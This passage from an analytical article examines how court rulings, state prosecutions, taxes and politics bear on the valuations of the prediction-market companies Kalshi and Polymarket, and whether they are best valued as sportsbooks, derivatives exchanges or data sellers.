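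Two federal appeals courts have given opposite answers. In April 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled 2-1 for Kalshi, holding that the CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction, as NBC Sports' *The legal battles continue over prediction markets* reports. New Jersey had argued that the federal law doesn't cover the "subfield" of sports betting, according to JURIST's *US federal court rules platform Kalshi can continue offering sport event contracts* (2026). The ruling was on a preliminary injunction, which protects Kalshi only while the case continues.

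In late August the Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada. Evans reports in *Polymarket Reportedly Hits $21B Valuation in New $1B Funding Round* that the court found that contracts on winners, point spreads and players' performances function as sports bets no matter which exchange lists them. The judges also relied on a CFTC rule that registered exchanges "shall not" list contracts involving gaming. Kalshi and the CFTC said the rule leaves the agency discretion, but the court held that it applies as written until the CFTC changes it. According to the opinion, sports made up 95% of Kalshi's 2025 revenue, somewhat higher than InGame's figure of 89% of taker fees. InGame reports that Nevada is already enforcing its ban.

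The wording of the federal definition of a swap favours Kalshi, because a championship game plainly has economic consequences for advertisers, hotels and the teams. But the same reading would make every bet on a game a swap. Federal law requires swaps sold to the general public to trade on a registered exchange, so ordinary sportsbooks would have been breaking federal law for years, and it's hard to believe Congress meant that.

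The states' case is strongest on history. Their attorneys general say that states have regulated gambling for more than a century, and that the Supreme Court reaffirmed this role in 2018, when it struck down a federal law against sports betting in a New Jersey case. Kalshi replies, in a passage quoted by InGame, that state laws "frustrate the CFTC’s exclusive authority to regulate registered exchanges". Fifty sets of rules would be unworkable for a national futures market in wheat, but that argument applies to football only if football contracts belong in such a market.

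### The Supreme Court case

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on 2 September 2026 to review the Third Circuit's ruling. The case is *Flaherty v. KalshiEX, LLC*, according to Defi Rate's *Sports Prediction Market Fight Gets First Supreme Court Filing*. Mary Jo Flaherty, interim director of the state's gambling regulator, and Attorney General Jennifer Davenport filed the petition, according to Front Office Sports' *Prediction Markets Arrive on Supreme Court's Doorstep* (2026). They ask whether federal or state authorities should regulate sports event contracts.

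The Supreme Court rejects most petitions, but it often takes cases on which appeals courts disagree. By November, three appeals courts had ruled on Kalshi's claim, splitting two to one, and three petitions were pending, according to Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. Vladeck, a law professor, thinks the Court will have to step in. Thirty-nine states, the District of Columbia, the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, a Native American tribe, have urged it to take New Jersey's case, according to Tupikova (2026), in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*.

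In early December, Kalshi accepted that the appeals courts disagree but asked the Supreme Court to wait until the CFTC issues a new rule, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait* (2026). A rule that clearly allowed sports contracts would remove one of the Ninth Circuit's two grounds. It would affect the other less, because courts decide for themselves what "swap" means in the statute.

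The date of a ruling depends on whether the Supreme Court accepts the case in the next few weeks. The Court hears arguments until April and normally has to accept a case by January to fit it in. If it accepts this one by then, a ruling is likely by the end of June 2027, the date discussed in *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June* (Grigera Naón, 2026). If the justices wait for the CFTC, the earliest argument would be in October 2027 and the ruling could come as late as June 2028. PitchBook bases its valuation on earnings in that same year.

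### What $40 billion implies about the ruling

Unlike the price of an event contract, Kalshi's share price implies odds of a Kalshi victory only if we assume what the company would be worth with and without sports. Suppose it would be worth $8 billion without sports (its $1 billion of non-sports revenue at the current multiple of 8) and $42.1 billion with its sports business secure, as in PitchBook's optimistic case. A price of $40 billion then implies a 94% chance of keeping sports, since 0.94 × 42.1 + 0.06 × 8 is about 40. But if a secure Kalshi would be worth $65 billion, the same price implies only a 56% chance.

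Nobody knows what Kalshi would be worth after a legal victory, so it's impossible to tell how much of its valuation reflects confidence about the law and how much reflects optimism about growth. An event contract doesn't have this problem, because everyone knows it pays $1 if the event happens. Both calculations also treat a legal defeat as total. Kalshi could still apply for licences in the states that allow sports betting, keep its customers abroad, and wait for Congress to act. These options are the best argument for PitchBook's mild pessimistic case.

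### State lawsuits, criminal charges and taxes

More than ten states are in court with prediction market companies, according to 鲍. In its July 2026 suit, New York has already obtained an order against sports bets by people under 21, and it is also asking the court to confiscate Kalshi's proceeds. The CFTC used emergency powers to direct Kalshi to keep operating, citing market stability.

Utah went further in late October, when its prosecutors charged Kalshi and its founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara, with felonies. The CFTC had sued Utah a day earlier to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Gouker (2026) reports in *Kalshi, Utah, And The Consequences Of Playing Chicken With States* that the founders will apparently have to appear in court in person. Gouker doesn't think they should go to jail, but says the industry has been playing chicken with the states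 for almost two years.

Utah has about 1% of the American population, so losing fees there would barely reduce Kalshi's revenue. The charges against the founders matter more, because a company preparing to list its shares has to tell investors that its chief executive faces prosecution. Other states could also copy Utah if the courts don't dismiss the charges.

Taxes are a smaller threat. In July North Carolina passed a law that taxes net trading fees at 6% and lets exchanges with a CFTC licence operate if they pay. If every state charged the same, the tax would take at most $384 million of the revenue PitchBook forecasts for 2030, or about a tenth of the earnings it forecasts. Investors should be glad to accept that in exchange for legal certainty.

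Kalshi hasn't been consistent about taxes. When Kentucky passed a similar tax, a coalition that includes Kalshi and Polymarket sued to block it. Yet before New York sued, Kalshi offered to pay tax there and suggested the state could receive billions of dollars over five years, according to people who spoke to The Information. New York has about 6% of the American population, so its share of $5 billion in annual revenue would be about $300 million, or $1.5 billion over five years. The offer makes sense only if Kalshi expected to grow much larger, was willing to pay a very high rate, or was counting taxes from other companies too.

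### Support and scrutiny in Washington

The Trump administration has strongly backed prediction markets, and the president's son Donald Trump Jr. has had ties to both companies. He is a partner at 1789 Capital and advises Polymarket. He also advised Kalshi until 12 November 2026, when Kalshi ended the relationship, citing his links to Polymarket. In March he urged Republican attorneys general to support federal rather than state regulation, according to people at the meeting.

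Both valuations therefore depend partly on the current government. Democrats, who are more critical of these markets, made large gains in the midterms. One House Democrat had already demanded records from 1789 Capital about its investments and its hiring of Trump, and the firm's lawyers dismissed the conflict-of-interest accusations. A new president will take office in January 2029 and can choose a CFTC chairman who sides with the states. PitchBook's revenue forecast is for the following year.

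Federal support doesn't fully protect Polymarket. According to Gouker, the CFTC had reportedly reopened an investigation by October into Americans' access to Polymarket's international exchange. If many of the exchange's customers are Americans using virtual private networks, stricter blocking would cut its revenue. A fine would probably matter less, since the one in 2022 was $1.4 million.

In November the Senate passed a bill to ban bets on death, assassination and war. Polymarket doesn't charge fees on geopolitical trades, so the ban would cost it little revenue and would hurt people who use the forecasts more than shareholders.

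### When the shares might be listed

Kalshi has talked informally with banks about listing in 2027 at the earliest. Wellington's arrival fits that plan, because the asset manager often buys into private companies before they list (龙, *Kalshi寻求400亿美元估值融资，红杉与Wellington洽谈领投*). One person involved told reporters that the October round was supposed to be the last private one, but two weeks later Kalshi was discussing another at a $65 billion valuation.

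Staying private is attractive while private investors pay prices this high, but the public may then not see audited accounts before the Supreme Court rules. If Kalshi lists in early 2027, buyers will be able to read its accounts before they know how the Court will rule.

### Sportsbook, derivatives exchange or seller of information

Investors and the companies give reasons for the valuations that go well beyond sports. In 2025 Kalshi described itself as a "next-generation CME for the 21st century". Philippe Laffont, the founder of Coatue, said of event contracts in May 2026: "Consumers have already embraced it, and we believe institutions will follow." When Kalshi announced the same round, it said institutions want to hedge and to get "continuous, market-based signals on future outcomes". All three statements describe a derivatives exchange, and only the last mentions forecasts.

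Most of Kalshi's revenue, roughly $4 billion, comes from sports, which makes it similar to a sportsbook. At DraftKings' revenue multiple, that part would be worth $8 billion to $12 billion. The other $1 billion would be worth $10 billion to $15 billion at the multiples of ICE and CME. The total, $18 billion to $27 billion, is well below a $40 billion valuation.

Sports alone could explain that gap. Kalshi is growing far faster than any of those companies, and a sportsbook that could serve customers aged 18 and over in all 50 states, without paying state taxes or risking its own money, would deserve a much higher multiple than DraftKings. If so, much of Kalshi's valuation comes from its legal position.

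Kalshi's newer products are better evidence for valuing it as a derivatives exchange. Kalshi says its commodities business passed $100 million in annualised fees within three months and that trading in its perpetual futures has reached $83 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Coatue, Balyasny and Millennium back Kalshi in $1bn funding round*. Hedge funds and trading firms joined the October round. Kalshi plans to add share indices, perpetual futures on single stocks and contracts on the price of computing power.

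Commodities still bring in only about 2% of Kalshi's revenue, and the exchange launched its crypto perpetuals without fees. The trading firms may also have invested because of sports betting, since someone has to take the other side of customers' combos. A successful derivatives exchange wouldn't necessarily produce more forecasts, because perpetual futures don't give probabilities.

Contracts for hedgers are more promising in that respect. Gouker (2026), in *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge*, quotes Kalshi's example of Adam Farr, who runs a property company in the ski town of Big Sky, Montana. Farr bought No on the resort opening before 22 November, which pays out if the resort opens late, when he would lose early bookings. Every other business in town can use the price as a forecast. But the market is tiny, and the people who run the ski lifts know more about the opening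 date than anyone Farr is likely to trade with. Kalshi has also launched contracts on the results of drug trials, where insider knowledge would be a larger problem.

Neither company has any reported revenue from selling information yet. At 15 times annual sales, Kalshi would need to sell about $270 million of data a year to justify a tenth of its valuation. It may also have to pay for the data it uses. FlightAware, a flight-tracking company, sued Kalshi in August, alleging that it used FlightAware's data without permission for contracts on flight delays.

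ICE's stake in Polymarket looks like the best support for this reading, because ICE sells Polymarket's data to investors, but the stake could have been profitable even if nobody had bought the data. If ICE paid $1.6 billion for its shares and they are worth more than $4 billion at the August price, its paper gain is more than it could plausibly earn from the data for years.

The sportsbook reading fits the present best, and investors are paying extra for a chance at the derivatives exchange. The published valuations give no sign that they are paying a noticeable amount for forecasts. Several facts could change that picture:

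- **Audited accounts.** A listing document would show how much Kalshi earns from data, from economic and political contracts, and from combos, which its public statements lump together or leave out.
- **Revenue in 2027.** The year has no men's football World Cup and no national election in the United States. An exchange that institutions use for hedging should hold up between February and August, when there is no American football either.
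- **Nevada.** If customers there kept trading on other subjects after the ban on sports contracts, Kalshi has a business that could survive a defeat in the Supreme Court. If most of them left, it is a sportsbook.
- **The direction of payments for prices.** An information business would be charging CNN and CNBC instead of paying them, and customers would renew their data subscriptions at higher prices.
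- **The next funding round after a ruling.** If Kalshi lost and investors still valued it at $30 billion, they would have to be paying for something other than American sports bets.
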